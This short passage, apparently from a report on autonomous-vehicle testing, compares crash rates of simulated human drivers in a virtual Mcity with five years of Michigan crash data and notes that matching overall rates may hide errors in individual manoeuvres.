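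Human crash records are more directly useful for checking simulated traffic. In a simulated Mcity, the virtual human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 that Liu and colleagues took from five years of Michigan crash data. The mix of crash types was also similar to Ann Arbor's. This supports using the model to represent human drivers, though the overall rate could match even if the model got individual manoeuvres wrong.
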